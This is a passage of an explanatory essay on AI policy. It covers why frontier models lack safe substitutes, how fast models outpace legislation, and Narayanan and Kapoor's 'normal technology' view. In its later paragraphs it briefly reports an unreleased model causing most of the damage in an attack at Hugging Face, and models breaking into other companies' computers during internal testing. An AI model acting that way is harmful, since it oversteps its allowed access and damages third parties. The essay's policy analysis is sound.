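The four months are an average, so a comparable open model won't necessarily appear on that schedule. An open model that matches a closed one on general tests can still be worse at hacking, and a developer may decide not to publish a model's weights. The rule would still apply to the newest closed models, so it could delay the spread of each new ability. California's and New York's laws avoid the rule's gap because they apply whether or not a developer publishes its weights. However, a developer in another country might publish a model that no American state can control in practice.

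### No ready substitute

A country that closes a coal-fired power station can replace its electricity with wind and solar power. The supply then varies with the weather, but appliances work the same way. A company that is not allowed to release its best model has no such substitute, because nobody sells an equally capable model that is known to be safe. It can use an older or more specialised model, or hire people, but it gives up some of what the new model could do.

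This probably raises the cost of strict limits, which makes support for them harder to sustain. In the support model, it would mean a higher k. It matters much less for audits and incident reports, which take time and money but let a company keep its product. A reliable way to make powerful models safe would lower the cost of strict rules, just as substitutes for CFCs lowered the cost of restricting them, but nobody knows how soon researchers will find one.

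### A technology that changes before the law does

After Three Mile Island, American regulators could spend years improving the rules because utilities were still running much the same kinds of reactor. Frontier AI is unlikely to stay the same for that long. If training costs kept growing 2.4 times a year, they would rise about 3.7-fold in 18 months, the time Kefauver's bill took. Higher spending doesn't guarantee a more capable model, but companies spend more because they expect one. By September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models in July's attack.

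A law passed in response to an incident can therefore be out of date when it takes effect. The next model may have a danger that the incident did not reveal, or may no longer have the fault that worried legislators. Rules that specify a result, such as being able to shut a model down, should last longer than rules about how a particular generation of models works. Result-based rules also need inspectors who understand the new models. If inspectors fall too far behind, the speed of change alone could cause tipping.

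### Is AI a normal technology?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments have more time than this suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its abilities improve quickly. Someone has to turn a new method into a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. The history of energy published by Funcas, a Spanish research foundation, similarly argues that coal would have provided little more than better heating without the steam engine.

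Slow adoption by firms supports the view in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread gradually. The paper notes that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Later figures are higher, though the paper's argument would lead us to expect a gap between trying AI and reorganising work around it. "AI as Normal Technology" concludes that governments should mostly make society better able to withstand harm, and it opposes restricting powerful AI to a few companies because this would concentrate power.

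The main evidence against them is that some dangers arise before AI is widely adopted. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a survey of firms would have found no use of it. Mythos alarmed the US Treasury while Anthropic was still limiting access to it. AI companies can also use their own models to develop the next ones before hospitals or banks adopt them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack was an ordinary security failure, which better precautions might have prevented. That is fair, but it makes safety depend on one company's precautions, even if the rest of the economy changes slowly.

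The argument that slow adoption gives legislators more time is stronger for some rules than for others. The EU's high-risk duties cover uses that spread only as fast as employers and banks adopt them, so postponing these duties may have done relatively little harm. But slow adoption gives legislators no extra time to regulate models that can break into other companies' computers during an internal test.
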